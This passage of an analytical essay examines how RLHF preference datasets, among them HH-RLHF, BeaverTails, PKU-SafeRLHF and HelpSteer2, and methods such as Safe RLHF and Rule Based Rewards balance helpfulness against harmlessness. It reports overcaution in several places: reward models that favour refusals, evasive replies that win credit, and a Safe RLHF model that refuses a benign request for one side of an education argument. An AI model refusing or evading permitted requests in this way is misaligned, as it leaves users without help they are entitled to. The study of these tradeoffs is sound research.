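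The exact order of the principles is less reliable. If 15–20% of the Anthropic pairs contain a conflict, there are roughly 350 to 470 conflicting pairs for 210 possible combinations of two principles. If two principles conflict only ten times and one wins seven, the 95% confidence interval for its share of wins runs from about 40% to 89%. Counting wins can also overstate the evidence, since the atheism example counts as four wins but comes from one decision.

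A principle can also rank highly because it tends to favor the same replies as something else that raters care about. Suppose raters care only about avoiding harm, and in 80 of 100 conflicts between "avoid professional advice" and "be helpful", the reply that avoids professional advice is also the less harmful one. Raters will choose that reply 80% of the time, which puts "avoid professional advice" 1.39 points above "be helpful", even though no rater considered either principle. A regression that included all the principles at once could partly correct for this.

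Another published example suggests that evasive replies may benefit from this problem. A user asks whether people are still trying to convict Trump for inciting a riot. In the preferred reply, the assistant says the question is too broad and asks for a clearer one. GPT-4o credited the reply with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding professional advice and being "confident in responses". The last label is misleading, because the full principle is to give no information unless the model is very confident that it is valid. A reply that gives no information will satisfy many prohibitions, so some of the preferences credited to these principles may actually reflect a preference for evasion. The researchers selected their examples to show disagreements between language models, so the examples do not show how common this is.

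### Choices against a consensus

Buyl and colleagues call a choice "arbitrary" if it goes against a consensus of the principles. In pairs with a consensus, 28.9% of choices were arbitrary in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Choosing at random would give 50%. Raters would produce the Anthropic figure if they followed the consensus in 42% of these pairs and guessed in the other 58%.

The researchers compare raters to judges, who also have to apply broad principles to particular cases. They conclude that raters have too much unchecked power and warn that alignment could become a "kangaroo court". The comparison is useful for thinking about conflicts, but a judge is supposed to know the law. These raters had never seen the 21 principles, so "arbitrary" is too strong a word for many of their choices.

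The measure, like the GPT-4 comparison in *Elephant in the Room*, can penalise a rater who correctly judges a confused reply less harmful than a helpful but slightly risky one. It also counts a consensus of one principle the same as a consensus of ten.

GPT-4o's mistakes also raise the raters' measured rate of arbitrary choices. If its consensus is wrong in 10% of pairs, raters who judge every pair perfectly will still appear arbitrary 10% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which answer was better, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but, as they point out, the consensus was its own. On Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 went against it more often, 9.3% and 15.6% of the time, but still much less often than the raters, at 28.9%. However, the models could decline to choose, and the researchers left those pairs out. If the models skipped the difficult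 pairs, they would look more consistent than raters who had to choose.

Some of the raters' departures were probably noise. Two reward models trained on the same kind of data went against the consensus in 21.8% and 22.9% of cases, less often than the raters did. A reward model can learn a systematic preference but has difficulty learning random mistakes, so the difference of six or seven percentage points may be mostly random error. The remaining departures could come from Anthropic's narrower question, GPT-4o's mistakes or real preferences that the list does not cover.

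### Helpfulness, honesty and refusals in HH-RLHF

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method on all of HH-RLHF, which combines Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo tagged each reply in the 160,800 pairs separately, answering yes-or-no questions such as whether the last reply was helpful.

| Tag | Chosen replies | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
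| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| Harmless | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Honest | 96.3% | 93.5% |
| Coherent | 87.3% | 79.8% |
| Refusal | 4.8% | 4.8% |

On average, chosen replies were slightly better on all the desirable qualities. In 73% of pairs, the helpful and harmless tags did not favor either reply. These averages also do not show which quality raters prioritized when one reply was more helpful and the other more harmless.

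The equal refusal rates may seem to contradict Anthropic's claim that its raters rewarded evasiveness. But Anthropic made that claim about the harmlessness comparisons, which are only about 27% of the data. Raters on the helpfulness task had good reason to reject refusals, and the two tendencies could cancel out. The following invented figures would produce the same totals:

| Part of the data | Share of pairs | Chosen replies that refuse | Rejected replies that refuse |
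|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 27% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Helpfulness | 73% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Combined | 100% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

If no pair contained two refusals, a refusal would win 64% of the time in the harmlessness part and about 41% in the helpfulness part. Separating the tags by task would show whether the actual win rates differ in a similar way. The tag also covers only refusals to comply, so it may miss evasive replies that claim not to understand the question.

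The reward models that Revel and colleagues studied show some evidence of a hidden preference for refusals. They compared two models from the open-source OpenAssistant project, one trained without HH-RLHF and one trained on the same sources plus HH-RLHF. They estimated how each tag affected a reply's score when the other tags stayed the same. The effect of refusing rose from −0.12 points without HH-RLHF to +0.61 with it, and the effect of being harmless rose from −0.85 to +2.09.

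In the model trained on HH-RLHF, helpfulness added 1.08 points, harmlessness added 2.09, and refusal added 0.61. A harmless but unhelpful refusal therefore scores 2.70, while a helpful but harmful reply scores only 1.08. A reply that is both helpful and harmless scores 3.17, slightly more than the refusal. The model thus rewards refusal itself as well as harmlessness, but not enough for a refusal to outscore a safe and helpful answer. This is only indirect evidence about the raters.

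The honesty tag deserves particular caution because GPT-4 Turbo called more than 90% of replies honest, and its instructions did not define the word or tell it to check facts. In the reward model trained on HH-RLHF, replies tagged honest scored 0.17 points lower when the other tags stayed the same, even though chosen replies were tagged honest more often. This negative effect depends on how GPT-4 Turbo separated honesty from qualities such as coherence, so it does not prove that raters disliked honesty.

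Revel and colleagues also used the tags to predict which reply a rater should prefer. When one reply was only helpful and the other only harmless, they predicted the helpful one, saying this followed Anthropic's approach. But Anthropic's raters never had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and those on the harmlessness task should have made the opposite choice. A mismatch with these predictions is therefore weak evidence of rater error.

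### Principles generated from choices

A list written in advance can leave out what mattered to raters. *Constitutional AI* used written principles to generate choices between answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this by starting from the choices and searching for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce them.

The model first takes pairs with the raters' choices and proposes principles that might explain those choices, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each of these principles to the pairs, and the program keeps those that best predict the raters' choices and apply often enough, by default in at least 10% of pairs. Results were worse on every dataset the researchers tried when they skipped this test, so a principle that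 plausibly explains one choice often fails on others.

They first tried the method on artificial data with known rules, including a preference for cats over dogs and for lemon over raspberry ice cream. The generated lists often came close to the real rules. But each dataset had only 30 pairs and three rules, so they were much simpler than ordinary preference data.

A harder test used human choices from AlpacaEval, a dataset for comparing assistants. GPT-4o already agreed with most of the choices without a list of principles, and adding one did not help. High agreement here is therefore poor evidence that the list is right, since the model may be relying on its existing preferences. When the researchers reversed all the choices, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of them without a list, but with 66% when given a list generated from the reversed choices. These results came from pairs the program had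 not used to write the list, so the principles carried information about the choices.

Findeis and colleagues also searched for undesirable principles in about 13,000 choices from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. A principle favoring the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" correctly predicted 57.1% of the Chatbot Arena choices to which it applied and 57.7% of those in PRISM. A principle favoring neutrality over information correctly predicted 58.0% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. Raters more likely wanted detail than excessive length, and the first principle describes the same answers in less flattering words.

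The researchers acknowledge that their principles may predict choices without having caused them, and that several lists can explain the same choices equally well. For example, if the longer answer in every pair also contains more examples, "choose the longer answer" and "choose the answer with more examples" will predict the same choices, though a developer might welcome one preference and want to correct the other.

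False explanations are more likely to fit small samples. In one demonstration, the researchers wrote personal lists of principles for two Chatbot Arena users from 9 and 12 choices, with no separate choices to test the lists on. A principle that picked answers at random would have a 1 in 512 chance of matching all nine choices, so a program that tests several hundred candidates could easily find one by luck.

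### Frequency, preference and human checks

The same group later built a tool that can use either generated principles or a fixed list of traits. In Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), *Feedback Forensics*, a language model judges which answer shows more of each trait, and the tool compares its verdicts with people's choices. It reports a "strength" for each trait:

$$\text{strength} = (2p - 1) \times \text{relevance}$$

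Here p is how often people chose the answer with more of the trait, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the model detected a difference. On data from Chatbot Arena, the traits with the highest scores were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). More confident statements scored 0.10, and refusals scored −0.05.

A trait that rarely differs between answers cannot have a large strength, so these figures do not show that voters cared more about formatting than facts. In the group's earlier study, the principle about excessive length applied to 97% of Arena pairs, so a strength of 0.16 means people chose the longer answer about 58% of the time. If answers differed in factual correctness in only 15% of pairs, a strength of 0.11 would mean people chose the more accurate one 87% of the time. If refusals occurred in 8.8% of pairs, as in one of Movva and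 colleagues' checks, a strength of −0.05 would mean refusing answers won only about 22% of the time. Comparing priorities would still require pairs in which the traits conflict.

In MultiPref, where experts and non-experts judged the same answers, the tool measured a strength for verbosity of 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgements and 0.37 in both sets from non-experts. Expertise seems to reduce the preference for longer answers slightly, but experts still favoured them.

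All of these results depend on whether the judging model applies the principles as people would. Findeis and colleagues checked this more directly than the other studies did, comparing model and human labels for traits and using the results to choose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge. Revel and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's tags with those of two smaller models on 1% of the data and found good agreement on harmlessness, somewhat less on helpfulness and sometimes none on eloquence. But agreement between models can reflect shared mistakes, and poor agreement may come from the smaller models' errors. Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o for order effects but otherwise relied on earlier evidence that language models can match human annotators. They accept that judging even one principle, such as "reject cruelty", can itself require discretion.

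A better test of whether raters followed their instructions would use those instructions as the principles and check the model's judgements against careful human ones. Adding other principles afterwards could help explain why raters departed from their instructions.

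## Datasets that rate each criterion separately

Buyl and colleagues needed a language model to judge which answer followed each principle, because Anthropic's raters had recorded only one choice per pair. Researchers can instead ask raters to judge each criterion separately. Raters then say which answer is more helpful and which is less harmful, but not which difference matters more, so they cannot put the two criteria in the wrong order. Whoever designs the training must still choose between a helpful but harmful answer and a safe refusal.

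### Two questions about the same answers

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) believe their dataset, *BeaverTails*, was the first to separate helpfulness from harmlessness in this way. The researchers, at Peking University, took questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data and had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answer them. About 70 raters first labelled each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

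Raters here judged helpfulness without considering harm, so detailed, accurate instructions for making methamphetamine count as both helpful and extremely harmful. For harmlessness, the researchers imposed a rule that every safe answer ranks above every unsafe one, and raters used their own judgement only to rank answers within each group.

The safety label covers the question and answer together, so a refusal of a dangerous request counts as safe, while other safety datasets treat the request itself as a problem. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes most of the reversed labels in its BeaverTails sample to this difference and to mismatched categories of harm. A safe answer can also be unhelpful. Chehbouni and colleagues ran their own classifier on the answers that BeaverTails raters had judged harmless, and it marked 19% as unhelpful.

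Raters often disagreed with one another even when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, compared with 81.68% of safety labels.

### How often the two judgements conflict

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favour different answers in 53.83% of BeaverTails pairs. Two unrelated labels would disagree 50% of the time, so the figure by itself suggests that knowing which answer is more helpful barely helps predict which is safer. The paper instead takes the figure as a sign of strong conflict.

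Disagreement between raters may hide a stronger conflict, because random errors pull the rate towards 50%. Suppose that each label comes from one rater, that errors are equally likely on every pair, and that errors on one criterion are independent of errors on the other. If c is the observed rate of conflict, t the underlying rate, and a_H and a_S the rates of agreement on helpfulness and harmlessness, then

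$$1 - 2c = (1 - 2t)\sqrt{(2a_H - 1)(2a_S - 1)}$$

With the BeaverTails figures, t is about 66%. This estimate is rough because the same person judged both criteria, and one judgement may have influenced the other. The questions were also written to provoke harmful answers, so conflicts should be much rarer in everyday use.

In HelpSteer, a dataset of more ordinary requests, Li and colleagues found conflicts in 11.86% of pairs with three criteria and 17.94% with five. They count a pair as conflicting if any two criteria disagree, so adding criteria cannot lower the rate.

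A developer who trains on both labels has to settle these conflicts with weights. Suppose harmlessness gets a share w of the weight and helpfulness gets the rest. In a conflict pair, one label records a win for the safer answer and the other records a loss. The Bradley-Terry score gap that fits the two labels best is

$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

in favour of the safer answer. If w is 0.5, the pair teaches the model to be indifferent. If w is 0.8, the gap is 1.39 points, exactly what the model would learn if 80% of raters had chosen the safer answer in a single overall judgement. The developer's weight has taken the place of the raters' priorities.

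Li and colleagues also trained models on sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs contained a conflict. More conflicts led to worse results on both criteria, and with one method the model trained on 90% conflicts was hardly better than before training. However, models trained on fewer conflicts also responded less to changes in the weights. Removing conflict pairs therefore makes training easier partly because it removes the cases in which a priority matters. Instead of removing them, Li and colleagues had models write a third answer that beats both originals on both criteria, which works only if such an answer exists.

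### The Lagrange multiplier as a price on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses separate judgements without fixing the weight of each in advance. It trains a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a "cost model" on the harmlessness comparisons. The cost model also learns from the safety labels, which train it to score unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below zero.

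The safety labels matter because comparisons show which of two answers is more harmful, but not whether either is acceptable. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the comparisons alone, its scores matched the labels only 55.4% of the time. The first cost model trained with the labels matched them 95.62% of the time.

The goal is to make the assistant as helpful as possible while keeping its expected cost below a limit:

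$$\max_\theta\; E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C] \le -d$$

Here θ stands for the assistant's adjustable parameters, and −d is a limit that the researchers choose. To solve the problem, they add a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which turns the limit into a penalty:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[-E[R] + \lambda\,(E[C] + d)\right]$$

For each answer, training now rewards R − λC, where λ is the number of points of helpfulness the assistant must gain to justify one more point of harm.

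In an invented example, a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4, and a detailed but harmful answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2. The harmful answer scores 4 points higher on helpfulness (reward) and 6 points higher on harm (cost). If the weight on cost, λ, is 0.5, the extra harm subtracts 3 points, so the harmful answer ranks higher. If λ is 1, it subtracts 6 points, and the refusal ranks higher. The two are equal when λ is about 0.67.

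Training sets this price automatically. After each step, λ changes according to

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\lambda_{\text{old}}\,(E[C] + d)$$

where α controls the speed of adjustment. If average cost is above the limit, the price of harm rises, and if it is below, the price falls. Suppose λ is 0.5, α is 0.04, the limit is −3 and the average cost is −1. The price then rises to about 0.52, and it keeps rising until the assistant becomes safer. Once training settles at the limit, λ roughly equals the expected helpfulness that the developer could gain by loosening the limit by one point.

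This does not give safety strict priority. Dai and colleagues initially wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee and limited the average instead. If 95 answers have a cost of −4 and five very harmful ones have a cost of 10, the average is −3.3, which satisfies a limit of −3. Training also stops rewarding further safety once the average meets the limit, whereas a strict priority would favour the safer of two answers however safe both already were. At any point in training, cost has the same weight relative to helpfulness for every request, whereas OpenAI's InstructGPT rule allowed some loss of truth or harmlessness only when the stakes were low.

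The developer chooses the limit. Dai and colleagues set it at 0 in the first of three rounds of training and at −3 in the other two. Under the cost model, an answer with a cost of −3 has a 95% chance of being judged less harmful than a borderline one. No rater had to decide whether that limit was strict enough, or how much helpfulness to give up for it.

### What Safe RLHF achieved in 2023

The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the researchers' test prompts according to human raters. After three rounds, that rate fell to 2.45%. Human comparisons also showed large gains, of about 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Alpaca-7B was weak and had little safety training, so these gains are weak evidence of how much the method would improve a current assistant.

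Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight on harm (λ) during training, with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high fixed weights improved one criterion but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still gave worse results than Safe RLHF. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the final λ should lead to much the same tradeoff. Adjusting the weight is more practical because the developer can choose a level of harm and let training find the weight.

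The researchers' definition of harm also affects the result. In one of their examples of improvement, the second-round model lists advantages of restricting access to education when a user asks for them. The third-round model refuses because this "goes against every principle of equitable and quality education". The 14 harm categories include controversial topics and politics, so raters could reasonably call the second-round answer unsafe. Many people would call the refusal excessive, since the user asked only for one side of an argument.

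Other researchers still use this family of data. *GD$^2$PO* (2026) uses helpfulness and safety reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the successor dataset. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses the same dataset and describes another method, BFPO, that builds a global ranking of helpfulness and harmlessness into the training formula. With BFPO, the prescribed ordering is in the developer's code instead of the rating instructions.

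### Whether raters can keep the criteria apart

Dai and colleagues also had raters make a single overall choice between answers from the first round. The raters agreed on 61.65% of these choices, compared with 69.00% of separate helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements. The lower agreement on overall choices makes sense, because two people who see the same differences can still weigh them differently.

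Agreement with the researchers' own judgements also fell, from at least 90% with separate questions to below 80% with a single one. This comparison is less convincing than it looks because the researchers accepted a batch of separate ratings only if they agreed with at least 90% of a sample. The higher figure may therefore partly reflect which batches passed.

The method also relies on raters separating the criteria, which may not come naturally to them. Dai and colleagues learned in early discussions with the rating team that raters might struggle to understand "artificially decoupled" criteria, so they wrote two guides with examples. They tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who reached 90% accuracy against an answer key. Separate questions may therefore work well only with trained, carefully selected raters.

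The rating instructions for the successor dataset show how one criterion can affect judgments of another. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, tell raters to treat safety as independent of the answer's quality. Their example is a bomb recipe, which becomes more dangerous as it becomes more accurate and informative. But in another example, a user asks how to capture a Florida panther. One answer describes tranquillisers, while the other warns that the species is endangered and suggests supporting conservation. The instructions describe the second answer as correct, although it does not explain how to capture a panther.

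In a published record that shows a similar problem, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer explains how to use an intermediary and disguise the payment, and the other says that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The rater preferred the second answer on both harmlessness and helpfulness. The rater may have thought that the first answer was bad advice, or that a lawyer would be more useful to someone facing a lawsuit. But if helpfulness means answering the question asked, as it did for the methamphetamine instructions, the rater seems to have let safety affect the helpfulness rating.

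The procedure may encourage this, because raters see the safety labels before they judge helpfulness. For PKU-SafeRLHF, they also saw labels and analysis suggested by GPT-4. GPT-4 was later used for the first quality check, so a rater who often disagreed with it risked having a batch sent back. The resulting labels combine human and machine judgements, which makes them weaker evidence of what people would choose on their own.

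A question about a single criterion can also contain its own order of priorities. For helpfulness, the instructions rank accuracy first, then the amount of relevant information, then how well the answer follows the user's instructions. Raters give only one helpfulness preference, so they can depart from this order without the data showing it, just as they could in an overall choice. When both answers are refusals, the instructions tell raters to prefer the one that gives an explanation, much as Anthropic's revised instruction favoured thoughtful replies over evasive ones.

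Unusually, PKU-SafeRLHF's raters judged each criterion separately and also made a single overall choice for the same pairs, so researchers can observe the tradeoff directly. For example, if the separate judgements conflict in 500 pairs and the overall choice favours the safer answer in 400 of them, raters put safety first in 80% of those conflicts. Ji and colleagues used the overall choices mainly to compare ways of training. The table shows how often the trained models beat the versions they started from.

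| Starting model | Helpfulness, overall choice | Helpfulness, separate judgements | Harmlessness, overall choice | Harmlessness, separate judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained on separate judgements did better in every comparison, though the difference in harmlessness for Alpaca1 was only 0.4 points. But Ji and colleagues used ordinary RLHF for the overall choices and Safe RLHF for the separate judgements, so the training method could explain some of the difference.

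### Five ratings in HelpSteer2

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset focuses more on the quality of answers than on their safety. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how raters scored each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The same raters then had to choose the better of two answers, unless both were too poor to compare. They also recorded how much better their choice was and why.

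The strength of raters' overall preferences correlates at 0.9024 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Some of this consistency comes from the procedure, because people who have just scored one answer as more helpful are likely to choose it. When two answers tied on helpfulness, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs, so the scores don't capture everything that mattered to them.

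Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to predict all five ratings and another to predict helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model did slightly better on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known correct choices, averaging 93.0% against 92.4%. The researchers add that using one rating avoids having to decide how to weigh five. This leaves the decision to the raters, because the model learns whatever mixture of correctness, coherence and other qualities they had in mind when they scored helpfulness.

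Correctness may already count for a lot in that mixture. A wrong answer is usually less useful, so honest ratings of correctness and helpfulness should rise and fall together. The low rate of conflict in the original HelpSteer is consistent with this.

It also fits a less reassuring explanation, in which raters form a general impression of an answer and apply it to every scale. Hosking and colleagues' raters did something like this when they reported more factual errors in answers written for a different prompt. If a fluent answer contains an error that the rater misses, it may get top marks for both helpfulness and correctness. Giving correctness ten times as much weight won't fix the mistake, because the correctness rating is wrong.

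Researchers could tell these readings apart by inserting a factual error into an answer without changing its style. If only the correctness and helpfulness ratings fall, raters are probably judging the facts and treating accuracy as part of helpfulness. If the coherence rating falls too, raters' overall impression of the answer is probably affecting their ratings on separate criteria. If no rating falls, the raters missed the error.

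The written reasons should help explain what raters valued, but people may come up with reasons after they have chosen. The reasons seldom mention safety, as *Beyond Preferences* found, which is unsurprising if most of the requests are harmless. Training a model to write the reasons did not improve its predictions. A model trained to write them before naming the winner scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while a similar model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0%. Perhaps the reasons were incomplete, or learning to write them interfered with learning to choose.

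The cleaned data may also understate real disagreement about priorities. Three to five people judged most pairs, and Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements. They then removed pairs on which even those three differed widely, and the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. This cleaning is sensible if the aim is a clear training signal. But people who weigh criteria differently will disagree most on pairs where the criteria conflict, so the cleaning probably removes many of the pairs that would reveal those differences.

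### Scores compared with choices

Rating answers one at a time could also change raters' judgements. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people in a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data in two ways. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two answers or declared no preference.

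Neither format was clearly more reliable. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.48 for individual scores and 0.43 for comparisons that took into account how much better the winner was. When the researchers converted the scores into simple preferences, agreement was 0.38 for the converted scores and 0.40 for direct choices.

However, the formats often gave different results. Raters' direct choices exactly matched the preferences implied by their own scores 60% of the time, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.55. The pairs with the most disagreement in one format were mostly different from those in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the tasks may measure different things. Ordinary inconsistency could also explain some of the mismatch, but the study couldn't measure it because nobody repeated a task in the same format.

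The study compares overall scores with choices, rather than ratings of separate criteria with a single judgement. Its instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined and did not rank any criteria. It therefore cannot show whether a rubric would make raters follow a ranking of criteria more closely, though it does show that raters' answers can change with the form of the question.

A direct test would give all raters the same order of priorities and randomly assign them either to make an overall choice or to rate each criterion separately. The researchers would then apply that order to the separate ratings and compare both sets of results with expert labels. No such experiment appears to have been published as of October 2026.

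### Rules that replace the overall choice

OpenAI moved the decision further from raters. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu et al., 2024) reports that when safety instructions were not detailed enough, raters filled the gaps with their own preferences, which could make a model too cautious or judgemental. When ranking answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some raters favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in another country. These raters had made a reasonable guess about something the instructions left open, rather than rejecting a priority.

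Correcting the instructions would have required collecting new ratings or relabelling old ones. Mu and colleagues instead wrote the desired behaviour as small, specific rules, such as that a refusal should not be judgemental. A language model checks each answer against the rules, and the results feed directly into the training reward. When the policy changes, OpenAI can change the rules without asking raters to judge the answers again.

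In OpenAI's tests, this approach reached an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The score combines how well a model avoids unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. It measures how closely the model followed OpenAI's policy, not whether the policy was right. A rule requiring the US hotline number would produce the same unhelpful answer more consistently than the raters had.
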